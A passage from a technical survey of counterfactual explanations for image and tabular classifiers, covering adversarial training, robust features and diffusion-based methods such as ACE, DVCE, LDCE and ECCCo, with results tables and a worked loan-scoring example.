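| perturbed towards a class fixed by the original one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the strongest evidence that the perturbations contain patterns that predict the class in real photographs. If every dog is labelled "cat" in training, a classifier that learns what dogs look like will get every real dog wrong. Accuracy was still 43.7% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%, so the classifier must have learned patterns in the perturbations. On this account, adversarial training stops the classifier from using those patterns and leaves it with features that people also see.

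Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, doubt that non-robust patterns should be called features. They built datasets that contain only robust or only non-robust features and trained networks on them in several ways, with and without labels. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, training with labels on non-robust features alone kept 65% of the accuracy achieved with the full images. Contrastive learning, which uses no labels and teaches a network to recognise altered copies of the same image, kept only 7%. On robust features alone, training with labels kept 88% and contrastive learning kept 78%. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for one kind of training.

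This is a good reason not to treat them as knowledge about dogs and cats. It matters less for explanation, because a shortcut the classifier uses is still part of the reason for its prediction.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, start from the data manifold instead. At any realistic input, the gradient has one part along the manifold and one perpendicular to it. They prove that, for very small random noise, a model is insensitive to changes off the manifold exactly when its gradient lies almost entirely along the manifold. An attack that follows such a gradient initially moves the image towards other realistic images.

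The loan example shows the effect. The bank's score was 2 × income + savings − 4, and realistic applicants lay on a line along which savings rise by £20,000 for every £10,000 of income. The weights (2, 1) split into (0.8, 1.6) along that line and (1.2, −0.6) at right angles to it. The second part makes no difference to the ranking of realistic applicants, although it accounts for 36% of the gradient's squared length. Without it, and with the constant adjusted, the score becomes

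0.8 × income + 1.6 × savings − 3.1

and every applicant on the line scores exactly what she scored before. DeepFool told the refused applicant to change her income and savings by (0.6, 0.3) under the old model. Under the new one its answer is (0.375, 0.75), which is also what the search through a generator returned for the old model. Here the change to the model has done the generator's work.

Adversarial training penalises sensitivity in all directions alike, so it is not obvious why it would have this effect. Srinivas and colleagues argue that the classification loss counteracts the penalty along the manifold, where the classifier must be sensitive to tell the classes apart, and that nothing counteracts it in other directions. They do not have a full proof, but their measurements on CIFAR-10 fit the argument. As they strengthened the robust training, sensitivity off the manifold fell first,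 while sensitivity along it stayed about level. With very strong training, sensitivity along the manifold fell too, and so did accuracy.

They also compared the classifiers' gradients with those of a diffusion model, as a stand-in for a perfect classifier's gradients. The resemblance was greatest at intermediate levels of robustness. They measured the resemblance with a neural network, so this is indirect evidence about what people would see.

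The two accounts are compatible, but they imply different effects on accuracy. As in the loan example, a classifier can lose its sensitivity off the manifold without becoming less accurate, whereas losing patterns that help to predict the class lowers its accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training on full datasets lowered accuracy on unaltered images, although it helped when they had only a few digits to train on. Adversarial training therefore probably removes more than the useless part of the gradient.

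### From drawing to explaining

Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, use the attack to produce counterfactual explanations. From an image x, they search for the image z that

maximises the probability of the target class, subject to ‖z − x‖₂ ≤ ε

They use no generative model because they want the meaningful changes to come from the classifier itself. Using a fixed budget doesn't find the smallest sufficient change, but they show results for several budgets side by side, from 0.5 to 3 on CIFAR-10, so a viewer can see how the image changes as the budget grows.

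Adversarially trained classifiers are often very confident about images that belong to none of their classes. Augustin and colleagues therefore add a second term to the training, in a method they call RATIO. It takes miscellaneous photographs, lets an attack raise the classifier's confidence in them, and trains the classifier to assign equal probabilities to all classes anyway. As a result, the probability of "cat" tends to become high only after something cat-like has appeared. On CIFAR-10, the classifiers compared as follows:

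| Training | Budget in training | Accuracy | Accuracy under ℓ2 attacks of size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | none | 96.2% | 0.0% |
| adversarial | 0.5 | 90.8% | 70.4% |
| adversarial | 0.25 | 94.0% | 65.0% |
| RATIO | 0.25 | 93.5% | 70.5% |

RATIO is more accurate than adversarial training at the usual budget of 0.5, but the third row suggests that this is because RATIO uses a smaller budget. The extra term restores the robustness lost by using the smaller budget.

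The counterfactuals show pointed ears on cats, antlers on deer and wheels on cars. Augustin and colleagues judged them by eye, without ratings from other people. On CIFAR-10, they found that ordinary adversarial training produced counterfactuals that looked about as good. On larger photographs, the new features were often misaligned, so the results could look artificial.

Boreiko and colleagues moved the method to the full ImageNet and replaced ℓ2 with their ℓ1.5 compromise, usually with a budget of 50. They use the Frank–Wolfe algorithm instead of PGD because there is no efficient way to project an image back into the allowed region under this distance. At every step, the algorithm finds the allowed image furthest in the direction of the gradient and moves part of the way towards it. Any point between two allowed images is also allowed, so no projection is needed. The search takes 75 steps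 from each of five random starts.

Their ratings study used a single robust classifier, so it does not show whether robustness is necessary. Boreiko and colleagues address that question with sample pictures, in which an ordinary network reached high confidence in the target class without any visible sign of that class, while two robust networks did so only when recognisable features appeared. They also trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with ℓ2 budgets from 0.1 to 1. A budget of 0.1 was too small, budgets from 0.25 to 0.75 gave similarly good pictures, and a budget of 1 produced more artefacts. This matches the peak at intermediate robustness that Srinivas and colleagues measured.

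### Which classifier the picture explains

A clear explanation of a robust classifier is of little use to a company that uses an ordinary one. Boreiko and colleagues' robust ImageNet network is 57.5% accurate, while an ordinary network of the same design is 76.0% accurate. The robust network that Santurkar and colleagues used for their ImageNet pictures is only 45% accurate. Networks that differ this much in accuracy must often rely on different features to classify an image.

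Even when a retrained model is as accurate as the deployed one, its advice can be more plausible and still describe the deployed model badly. The two loan models agree about every realistic applicant, but if an applicant followed the advice (0.6, 0.3), the first would approve her and the second would give her a score of −0.54 and refuse. Freiesleben's warning about substitute models also applies here.

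One way to use the pictures despite this is to treat them as hypotheses about the deployed classifier and test them there. When Boreiko and colleagues asked for counterfactuals of the class "granny smith", a kind of apple, letters kept appearing in the pictures. They looked through the 1,300 training photographs of the class and found that 90 had watermarks, 53 of them from the agency iStockphoto. They then added that watermark to test images and measured precision, the share of images labelled "granny smith" that really belonged to the class:

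| Network | Precision before | Precision with watermark |
|---|---|---|
| robust network behind the counterfactuals | 61.1% | 43.8% |
| ordinary network of the same design | 90.3% | 53.2% |
| larger, more accurate ordinary network | 90.3% | 68.3% |

Using the robust network, they found a flaw that was even more pronounced in the ordinary one. Similarly, grid patterns in the counterfactuals for "white shark" led them to training photographs taken from inside diving cages. This procedure can only find flaws that the two networks share, so it misses any pattern that the ordinary classifier relies on but robust training has removed. Another option is to leave the ordinary classifier unchanged and restrict the attack to images that a generator can produce.

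A more radical reply is to deploy the robust classifier, so that the model being explained is the one in use. Ilyas and colleagues argue that as long as a model relies on patterns people cannot see, an explanation cannot be both faithful to the model and meaningful to people. Anyone who wants both has to start with how the model is trained.

Robust training lowers accuracy, but a small perturbation budget during training can limit the loss. RATIO lost less than three percentage points on CIFAR-10 and about one on a simplified ImageNet, though it lost seven on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. *MAGIC* (2022) similarly uses a "quasi-robust" classifier, trained with a low budget, so that one network can both classify accurately and synthesise images. Losing seven points is a serious drawback where errors do harm. But some of the lost accuracy may have come from cues such as watermarks,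 which would not help outside the test set anyway.

### Digits and house prices

Most of this evidence consists of pictures that the researchers judged themselves. In a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Are Neural Networks Robust to Gradient-Based Adversaries Also More Explainable?*, Senthilkumar (2024) measured the effect and included a tabular dataset of house prices, California Housing. For each dataset he trained one ordinary network and three robust ones, with PGD budgets of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3 per feature.

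To generate counterfactuals, he used a search that penalises distance and also favours inputs to which the network itself gives a high score for the target class. He stopped it at two different points. The first was just past the decision boundary, where the target class reaches a probability of 50%. The second was much later, when further steps hardly improved the result, which shows what the network treats as a typical member of the class. He measured implausibility as the average distance to the 100 nearest real examples of the target class, so lower is better:

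| Network | Accuracy | Implausibility at the boundary | Implausibility beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|
| digits, ordinary | 98.1% | 0.437 | 0.390 |
| digits, budget 0.3 | 96.9% | 0.412 | 0.221 |
| housing, ordinary | 85.7% | 1.673 | 2.358 |
| housing, budget 0.3 | 77.1% | 1.196 | 2.762 |

The two datasets use different distances, so only rows for the same dataset are comparable. On digits, robust training helped at both points, and much more beyond the boundary. On the housing data, all three robust networks gave clearly better counterfactuals at the boundary but less plausible ones beyond it, which show a typical member of the class according to the network. The boundary result is the relevant one for someone who wants to know the least that would have to change.

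Senthilkumar suggests that adversarial training pushed this picture away from the real data, and notes that a small change can alter the meaning of a table row far more than that of an image. The min-max formula assumes that no perturbation within the budget changes the true label. An image of a 3 still shows a 3 if each pixel changes by 0.3, but a district whose eight housing figures all shift by that much may really belong to the other class, in which case the network is trained on a wrong label. The drop in accuracy from 85.7% to 77.1% fits this explanation, but the thesis covers only one small network design per dataset, and two datasets cannot show that images and tables differ in general.

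### Training on the explanations themselves

Patrick Altmeyer, one of the thesis's supervisors, later co-wrote *Counterfactual Training*, which appeared in January 2026. It turns the reply about building explainable models into a training method. Adversarial training improves explanations as a side effect, whereas this method generates counterfactuals during training and penalises the network when they are implausible:

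1. Draw some training examples. For each one, pick a new class at random and a real example x⁺ of that class.
2. Run a counterfactual search against the current weights, and save the points it passes through.
3. If the search reaches the required probability, keep its last point x′ as the counterfactual.
4. From the saved points, take the last one at which no feature has changed by more than ε. Use it as an adversarial example, with the original label.
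5. Adjust the weights to lower the sum

classification loss + λ₁ · [s(x′) − s(x⁺)] + λ₂ · loss on the adversarial examples + λ₃ · penalty on large scores

Here s is the raw score of the new class. The second term lowers the counterfactual's score and raises the real example's score. If an unrealistic input can flip the network's prediction, training makes that input less effective. Once the counterfactuals resemble real examples, the two effects cancel out.

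Suppose the search for a refused applicant passes through points whose largest change is 0.04, 0.08, 0.12 and so on, and ends in approval at 0.5. With ε = 0.1, this single search supplies both an adversarial example labelled "refuse" (the point at 0.08) and a counterfactual (the last point). The point at 0.08 counts as adversarial in this method because the change is small, but other authors reject that definition.

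The method can also make a network less dependent on a feature that people cannot change, such as age. Before comparing the counterfactual with the real example, it copies the counterfactual's age into the real one. The comparison then doesn't penalise an unrealistic age, so the network has to make its counterfactuals plausible through the other features. The paper proves that this lowers the protected feature's relative weight in linear classifiers, under fairly strict assumptions about the data.

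The experiments cover four artificial datasets, four real tables and handwritten digits, with an ordinarily trained network as the baseline. These are the reductions for the real data and the average over all nine datasets. A negative number means that the result got worse:

| Dataset | Implausibility, by average distance | Implausibility, by comparing distributions | Size of change with a protected feature |
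|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.2% | 34% | 4% |
| California Housing | 10.7% | 63% | 44% |
| Credit card default | 10.1% | 50% | −18% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10.7% | 25% | 66% |
| Digits | 6.4% | −70% | −35% |
| Average of all nine | 15.6% | 25.3% | 18.5% |

The paper's introduction reports that implausibility fell "by up to 90%", but that figure comes from an artificial dataset of two concentric circles. By the first measure, plausibility improved by about 10% on three of the four real tabular datasets and hardly at all on Adult. By the second, it improved by 25% to 63% across the four, which is useful but much less than 90%. The −70% for digits has a standard error of 218 points, so it is too uncertain to show whether plausibility improved or worsened.

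Accuracy on unaltered data hardly changed, except on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, and accuracy under attack was far higher than the baseline's. So small networks trained on tabular data can become more explainable without the accuracy losses seen on ImageNet. The paper contains no tests on photographs, where those losses were largest.

Switching off parts of the formula showed that most of the gain comes from the comparison with real examples. The adversarial term alone also made counterfactuals for real tabular data more plausible, which conflicts with Senthilkumar's result for housing data beyond the boundary. The two studies generate their attacks differently and stop their searches at different points, and either difference could explain the conflict.

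The method also lowers the flip rate. The average falls only from 94% to 91%, but the rate falls from 100% to 72% on the credit card data and from 99% to 68% on Adult, where nearly a third of people would get no counterfactual with the search length tested. The paper argues that longer searches would find more counterfactuals, and that some of those the baseline finds are worthless. But it measures plausibility only for successful searches, so part of the improvement on these two datasets may come from leaving out the difficult cases.

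## Face images: attacking a classifier through an image generator

An attack on a robust classifier can draw a visible smile on a face. But most classifiers in use are not robust, and retraining one to be robust changes the model that needs explaining. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2023) introduces ACE, a method that leaves the classifier unchanged, puts an image generator in front of it, and runs an ordinary attack on the two networks together. The generator removes most faint patterns before they reach the classifier, so the attack has to find changes that survive the generator, such as raised corners of the mouth.

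### How a diffusion model cleans an image

ACE's generator is a diffusion model. To train one, a program mixes photographs with increasing amounts of random noise, and a neural network learns to undo the mixing one small step at a time. The noisy version of a photograph x₀ at step t is

xₜ = √āₜ · x₀ + √(1 − āₜ) · ε

where ε is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and āₜ falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last. If the trained network starts from pure noise, it produces a new picture. If it starts from a photograph with a moderate amount of noise, it returns a similar photograph with the same layout but slightly different details.

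Suppose ā = 0.81 and an attacker changes one pixel by 0.01. Mixing in noise shrinks the change to 0.009, while the noise at that pixel has a standard deviation of 0.44, nearly fifty times as large. The network then fills in what photographs usually contain, which includes eyes and mouths but not an attacker's small pixel changes.

*Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2022), an earlier paper by the same team, introduces DiME, which steers the denoising itself. At every step, DiME shifts the noisy image to lower the classifier's loss for the new class, with a penalty for looking different from the original. Because the classifier was trained only on clean photographs, DiME has to finish the denoising at every step to obtain a clean image for it. Starting from step 60, DiME needs about 1,800 passes through the diffusion model, while ACE needs about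 500.

### Attacking the cleaned image

ACE looks for the image x′ that minimises

L(F(x′), y′) + λ · d(x′, x)

where F adds noise to an image and removes it again, L is the classifier's loss for the new class y′, and d is the ℓ1 or ℓ2 distance. It works as follows:

1. Add noise to the current image up to a low level and denoise it. For small face images, this takes 5 of the diffusion model's 50 steps.
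2. Give the cleaned image to the classifier and compute the loss for the new class.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, going back through the classifier and all five denoising steps.
4. Take a PGD step, and repeat from the first step until there have been 50.
5. Build a mask. Divide each pixel's change by the largest change in the image, and mark every pixel that has a change above a threshold, usually 0.15, in the 15 by 15 square around it.
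6. Add noise to the attacked image and denoise it once more. At every step, replace everything outside the mask with an equally noisy copy of the original.

The filter F removes the faint, high-frequency patterns that an ordinary attack uses and pulls the image back towards combinations of pixels that occur in photographs. ACE drops PGD's budget ε and relies on the distance term instead, so a few pixels can change a lot. Denoising may alter a person's hair while the attack is changing the smile, so the mask keeps everything outside it identical to the original in the final image.

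Jeanneret and colleagues also tried the C&W attack and plain gradient descent. Both succeeded as often as PGD but needed twice as many iterations.

### Measuring realism

The main tests used CelebA, a collection of 200,000 photographs of celebrities with 40 yes/no labels such as "smiling" and "young". Researchers usually measure the realism of generated images with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). A network called Inception turns every image into a list of features, and FID compares the averages and spreads of these features in two sets of images. For a single feature with means m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, it would be (m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)². Two identical sets score 0. The results for changing the "smile" label were:

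| Method | FID | sFID | Similarity to the original face |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 3.17 | 4.89 | 0.73 |
| ACE with ℓ1 | 1.27 | 3.97 | 0.87 |
| ACE with ℓ2 | 1.90 | 4.56 | 0.87 |

With ℓ1, ACE's FID is 60% lower than DiME's. This exaggerates the improvement, because FID usually compares the counterfactuals with the photographs they came from. A counterfactual that alters only the mouth scores well because it shares most of its pixels with its original, and an invisible adversarial perturbation would get an almost perfect score.

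To remove this bias, Jeanneret and colleagues introduced sFID. They split the photographs in half, made counterfactuals from one half, compared them with the other half, and averaged the result over ten splits. By this measure, ACE's advantage shrinks to 19%. On the larger images of CelebA-HQ, ACE with ℓ2 beat DiME on FID when changing the "age" label (16.4 against 18.7) but was slightly worse on sFID (28.2 against 27.8).

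Neither measure checks whether the altered image looks like the new class. Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, use a stricter FID test on ImageNet. They divide the classes into two groups, alter images from one group to look like classes in the other, and compare the results with real images of those classes. Unaltered photographs get a poor FID of 41.5 in this test, so a method can't score well by leaving the image unchanged.

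### What the mask adds, and where ACE struggles

Jeanneret and colleagues compared the finished images with versions that lack the mask. A diffusion model can skip steps to save time at some cost in quality, and the attack uses such a shortened schedule. For the "smile" label, the versions compared as follows:

| Version | FID | sFID | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| attack only | 1.87 | 4.63 | 99.8% |
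| attack, then denoising with the shortened schedule | 8.31 | 10.30 | 100.0% |
| attack, then denoising with every step | 2.64 | 4.61 | 93.4% |
| attack, mask and inpainting | 1.27 | 3.97 | 99.9% |

Denoising the whole image again made the FID worse with either schedule, so the improvement in the last row comes from restoring the original outside the mask. In the third row, where the denoising used every step, about 6% of the faces went back to their old label. Jeanneret and colleagues expected this, because the attack had worked against the shortened schedule. Some of the changes were therefore tailored to one filter, much as an ordinary adversarial perturbation is to one network.

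ACE produces less varied explanations than DiME. When each method made several counterfactuals for the same photograph, the average perceptual difference between those counterfactuals was 0.110 for ACE and 0.213 for DiME. Varying the denoising schedule raised ACE's figure to 0.144. Jeanneret and colleagues attribute some of DiME's variety to changes in backgrounds and other parts that should have stayed the same. This is a fair point, but a method that always makes the same change, such as adding a smile, can miss other features that would also change the prediction.

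ImageNet was harder. On three pairs of similar classes, the flip rate with ℓ1 was 85% for two breeds of cat, 77% for cheetahs and cougars, and only 47% for zebras and sorrels (reddish-brown horses), counting both directions. With ℓ2, the rate was between 81% and 97%. Turning a zebra into a horse means recolouring most of the animal, which an ℓ1 penalty discourages. Some of the successful images also had a stable-like background, which suggests that the classifier uses the surroundings, something an edit confined to the animal would not reveal.

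ACE's reported flip rates also vary between papers. ACE's designers report at least 95% on their main datasets. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports lower rates for ACE, with 77.5% for smiles and 63.5% for age on CelebA-HQ, and 76.7% on zebras and sorrels. Different settings probably explain much of the gap, since ACE's designers chose the distance weight by looking at sample images and tuned the threshold separately for each dataset.

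### A frown and a pair of cheekbones

Many counterfactuals that changed "young" to "old" on CelebA-HQ contained a frown, so Jeanneret and colleagues then tested the effect of frowning on one real person. They photographed the person in the same setting, first without a frown and then with one, and the classifier's prediction changed from young to old.

Counterfactuals for "smiling" often had high cheekbones and red cheeks. The classifier labelled an unsmiling person with high cheekbones as smiling, and red make-up on the cheeks increased its confidence. Jeanneret and colleagues call high cheekbones "a realistic adversarial feature" because the prediction is wrong even though the photograph contains nothing artificial.

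These tests involved very few people, so they don't show how often a frown or high cheekbones would change a prediction. But they are better evidence about the classifier than any realism score, because no generator had altered the photographs. The same kind of check would be useful for driving scenes, where ACE changed the prediction between "forward" and "slow down" by adding the colours of traffic lights to buildings.

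### Borrowing a second classifier

Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations (DVCE), by Augustin and colleagues, steers the denoising as DiME does but estimates the clean image in a single step. Although faster, this isn't enough to prevent adversarial changes on ordinary classifiers. When they tried to turn a ladybug into a weevil, the classifier became 99% confident in "weevil" even though the picture had hardly changed. An attack can evidently survive a diffusion model that cleans the image too lightly.

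They therefore brought in a second, robust classifier. At every step, DVCE computes the gradients of both. If the robust classifier's gradient is more than 30° away from the explained classifier's gradient, DVCE replaces it with the nearest direction that is exactly 30° away:

direction = cos 30° · v + sin 30° · w

Here v is the explained classifier's gradient and w is the part of the robust classifier's gradient perpendicular to v, both scaled to length 1. The explained classifier contributes three quarters of the squared length (cos² 30° = 0.75) and the robust classifier one quarter (sin² 30° = 0.25). A small enough step in this direction always raises the explained classifier's score for the new class.

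The helper's quarter produces most of the visible change. Augustin and colleagues tried angles from 1° to 50°. The images often lacked any feature of the new class at 15° or less, where the helper supplies at most 7%, but all of them had such features at 30° and above. This suggests that the changes a viewer sees largely reflect what the helper has learned about weevils.

Two of their results support the method. Replacing the helper with either of two other robust networks changed the pictures about as little as changing the random seed. This is weak evidence, because robust networks may have learned similar features. The second result is stronger, because it shows that the helper does not pass on everything it relies on. The helper's own counterfactuals for "granny smith" contained letters, the sign of the watermarks described earlier, but these letters did not appear when it was used to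 explain two modern classifiers. Augustin and colleagues suggest that the two classifiers depend less on watermarks because they were first trained on a larger dataset, but say that this needs more analysis.

They also asked twenty researchers to judge 44 sets of images from three methods. All the images explained a robust classifier, so DVCE needed no helper:

| Description | DVCE | Attack on the pixels | Blended Diffusion |
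|---|---|---|---|
| has meaningful features of the new class | 62.0% | 48.4% | 38.7% |
| looks realistic | 34.7% | 24.6% | 52.2% |
| changes are subtle yet understandable | 45.0% | 50.6% | 31.0% |

The pixel attack is the ℓ1.5 method of Boreiko and colleagues, and Blended Diffusion is an image-editing technique. Blended Diffusion's images looked the most realistic, partly because it sometimes failed to make the requested change. In one case it was supposed to turn a siamang into a gorilla but left the photograph unchanged. The result looked realistic to 80% of participants, and 20% found meaningful gorilla features in it. Realism alone is a poor test of an explanation because the original photograph would pass it.

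### Letting the generator filter the gradient

Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, object that DVCE's helper classifier confounds its explanations. Their method, LDCE, does not use one. It uses a latent diffusion model, which compresses the image into a smaller grid of numbers and adds and removes noise there. A decoder then turns the grid back into an image and fills in the fine detail.

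LDCE also makes use of a classifier hidden inside the generator. Many diffusion models can estimate both how to make a noisy image look more like any picture and how to make it look more like a picture of, say, a zebra. By Bayes' rule, the difference between the two is the direction in which "zebra" becomes more probable:

∇ log p(zebra | x) = ∇ log p(x | zebra) − ∇ log p(x)

At every cell of the grid, LDCE compares this direction with the gradient of the classifier being explained. It keeps the classifier's gradient where the angle between the two is below a threshold and sets it to zero elsewhere. The generator can therefore block a change but does not add its own "zebra" direction.

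On ImageNet, this filter improved the FID from 21.7 to 14.0 but lowered the flip rate from 98.4% to 83.1%. Some of the lost flips were probably meaningless perturbations, but others may have come from real quirks of the classifier. The filter blocks both because it removes whatever the generator does not associate with the class. The letters might therefore pass through the filter if the generator learned "granny smith" from the same watermarked photographs as the classifier, but might not if it was trained on other pictures.

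### Pruning and steering the attack

Two methods from 2025 restrict the attack further. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) introduces ECED. To choose where the image may change, ECED first computes a heat map of the regions that support the original label and marks everything above a threshold as foreground. It then attacks the compressed image, setting the gradient to zero outside the foreground. Luu, Le and colleagues prove that the pruned gradient is always less than 90° from the full one, so a small enough step still lowers the loss.

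Pruning makes the attack slower to reach the new label. Luu and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the foreground has to change a good deal before the prediction flips. All the flip rates below are for a ResNet-50 network:

| Classes | ACE, ℓ1 | ACE, ℓ2 | LDCE | ECED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zebra and sorrel | 47% | 81% | 88% | 98.5% |
| cheetah and cougar | 77% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Egyptian and Persian cat | 85% | 97% | 99% | 100% |

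ECED has the best results in the table, but its generator also receives a text prompt naming the new class. The generator would therefore move the picture towards a sorrel even without the classifier's gradient. A run with the prompt and no attack would show how much of the flip rate is due to the generator. The mask is a separate problem, because if the classifier recognises horses partly by their stables and the heat map leaves out the background, ECED can't reveal this.

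CECAS, a method by Qiao and colleagues, uses causation to decide which changes to allow. They train an autoencoder to split the classifier's internal features into causal ones, which determine the true label, and spurious ones, which only occur together with it. They then penalize the attack for altering the spurious ones. In their example, ACE made some women look older by adding dark patches to their chins, apparently because older men in the data more often have beards. CECAS avoids the patches, and in their tests it flipped 97.9% of the smile predictions on CelebA-HQ.

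The resulting counterfactuals may give better advice about faces but explain the classifier less well. If the classifier treats a dark chin as a sign of age, a developer needs to know that. Qiao and colleagues accept that the classifier may rely on spurious features. Their measurements suggest that it does, because the flip rate fell steadily as they raised the penalty. They describe the remaining counterfactuals as more faithful to causal semantics, which concerns how faces age rather than how the network classifies them.

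*MaskDiME* (2026) adds masks to diffusion guidance. The masks follow the classifier's gradients, so the editable region can move during the search. *FiRe* (2026) describes ACE's approach as regularising an attack with a diffusion model. It points out that several latent and text-guided methods need conditioning or supervision beyond the explained classifier, a problem that ECED's prompt also raises.

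In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) build the classifier into the diffusion model. Its prediction passes through a layer of concepts that people can name, and a user can switch a concept on or off to see the image change. They argue that existing methods are fragile because they depend on an external classifier that has to work on noisy images. This criticism applies less to ACE, which removes the noise first. Their approach explains only classifiers built this way, so it doesn't help someone who already has a different one.

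### When a plausible picture gives the wrong reason

A generator can make an explanation less faithful by changing features the classifier doesn't use. In the bank's data from the earlier sections, realistic applicants had £20,000 more in savings for every additional £10,000 of income. Suppose the bank's model ignores savings and computes 2 × income − 3.5, with income in units of £10,000. An applicant who earns £10,000 scores −1.5 and needs £7,500 more income. A search through the generator would produce a counterfactual in which she earns £7,500 more and has £15,000 more in savings, because the generator changes the two together.

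On a face, the generator may similarly add bared teeth and narrowed eyes when it raises the cheeks, since they go together in real smiles. ACE's mask does not solve this problem because it selects pixels by how much they changed, not by whether the classifier reacted, so it would keep bright new teeth. A simple check is to undo each change separately and see whether the new prediction holds. If the bank still approves the applicant after her savings return to their old value, the savings were not part of the reason.

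The opposite error is to leave out a cue because it looks unrealistic. ACE's filter removes most of the invisible patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found useful to ordinary classifiers, so its attack can make little use of them. The resulting image may fairly represent how the classifier and the filter behave together but omit much of what the classifier uses on its own. Farid and colleagues add that social biases in the generator can carry over into the explanations and make them misleading.

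*Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (Altmeyer, van Deursen and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the conflict with a handwritten 9 and a small network trained without any robustness measures. It compares three methods of changing the image so that the network classifies it as a 7. Wachter's method produced an image almost indistinguishable from the 9. A greedy attack designed to make the network confident produced one that looked like an adversarial example. REVISE, which searches through a generative model, produced a plausible 7. The network gave all three a very high probability of being a 7, so its predictions can't show which is the best explanation.

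### Only as plausible as the model permits

Altmeyer and colleagues call a counterfactual plausible if it could have come from p(x | 7), the distribution of real sevens. They call it faithful if it could have come from p_θ(x | 7), the distribution of images that the network, with weights θ, has learned to associate with 7. In a good network the two distributions are close, so one image can be both plausible and faithful.

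To sample from the second distribution, they use the energy E(x), which is the network's logit for 7 with the sign reversed. Starting from random noise, they repeat the step

x ← x − (η²/2) · ∇E(x) + η · r

where η sets the step size and r is fresh random noise. Each step makes the image more "7-like" for this network, and the noise keeps the samples varied. The average distance from a counterfactual to these samples measures its lack of fidelity. The average distance to real sevens measures its implausibility.

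Their method, ECCCo, uses no separate generator. It minimises

classification loss + λ₁ · distance + λ₂ · E(x′) + λ₃ · uncertainty penalty

The energy term draws the image towards what the network associates with the new class. The uncertainty penalty uses conformal prediction, a method that determines from held-out examples which labels can't be ruled out for a given input, and it grows when several labels remain possible. Altmeyer and colleagues report that ECCCo performs as well as the leading methods, and that its counterfactuals are plausible only when the model has learned plausible patterns. An implausible counterfactual therefore suggests a problem with the model. Senthilkumar's results on digits are consistent with this, since his search, which also favoured low-energy images, gave more plausible ones for a robust network.

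But energy is an imperfect measure of what a classifier has learned. A classifier's probabilities depend only on the differences between its logits. Logits of 2 and 1 give probabilities of 73% and 27%, and so do logits of 7 and 6, but the energy of the first class is −2 in one case and −7 in the other. Two networks could therefore give the same probabilities for every input and still have different "faithful" counterfactuals. The comparison also favours ECCCo somewhat, because ECCCo lowers the energy directly and counterfactuals score better on fidelity when they are close to low-energy samples.

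### Telling the generator's work from the classifier's

A more direct test is to keep the generator and replace the classifier with an untrained one. Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023) did this in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*. They generated 92,400 images for seven classifiers, including an AlexNet with random weights. For each classifier, they turned DVCE's robust helper and its clean-image estimate on and off.

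With both turned on, the flip rate was 99% for a trained AlexNet, 95% for the modern network ConvNeXt, 45% for SimCLR (which learns mostly without labels), and 0% for the random network. The generator and the helper were the same throughout, so they cannot produce a flip by themselves. The 0% is not very surprising, though, because an untrained network probably gives almost every picture the same label.

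The flip rate also doesn't show where the visible features come from. The helper might produce a convincing leopard for the random network even though the network's prediction stays the same. Väth and colleagues define a measure that could detect this, the share of images that a group of other classifiers assigns to the new class. A high share for the random network would mean that the leopard came from the helper and the generator. The measure can mislead, though, because adversarial examples sometimes fool other classifiers too.

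### Can a noisy but faithful flip inform anyone?

Defenders of generators can reply that a faithful explanation is useless if nobody can understand it. Jeanneret and colleagues note that an ordinary attack's changes are unnoticeable and so give the user no real feedback. They also note that unnatural artefacts in a counterfactual can undermine fidelity itself, because it is hard to tell whether the prediction changed because of the object in the picture or because the picture was unlike anything in the training data. The changed prediction may then reveal little about how the classifier treats ordinary photographs.

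The reply holds for a person who wants to know why a photo booth rejected her passport picture. It is less convincing for a developer, who learns that the classifier is fragile when an invisible change flips its output, and that it has not learned what sevens look like when ECCCo produces an ugly 7. The reply also gives no reason to trust that a clear picture explains the decision correctly. A realistic smile that misidentifies the cause is worse than noise in one respect, because people are more likely to believe it.

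Testing the hypothesis from a counterfactual image on real photographs avoids much of this dilemma. Farid and colleagues used LDCE to find changes that would make a ResNet-50 correctly label images it had misclassified. For a young bald eagle, LDCE added the white head that only adults have. Other counterfactuals suggested that the network confused painted wooden spoons with maracas and closed-toe sandals with running shoes. The researchers collected 50 photographs of each kind from the internet, and the network misclassified 88% of the young eagles, 74% of the spoons and 48% of the sandals.

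They then retrained the network's last layer on half of the photographs, which reduced the error rates on the other half by 40%, 32% and 16%. The explanations had led them to real weaknesses. The photographs do not prove that the missing white head causes the errors, because young eagles also differ from adults in the colour of their bodies and tails. Editing only the head in real photographs, or comparing birds at different stages of growth, would test this more directly.

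## Text: swapping words to fool a classifier or to explain it

An attack on a photograph can change every pixel by a tiny amount, but the smallest change to a text replaces a whole character or word. Attacks on text therefore search through possible substitutions instead of following the gradient. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, which uses such a search to fool a classifier. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) introduced a method that uses one to explain a classifier's prediction.

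### Why a gradient step does not produce a sentence

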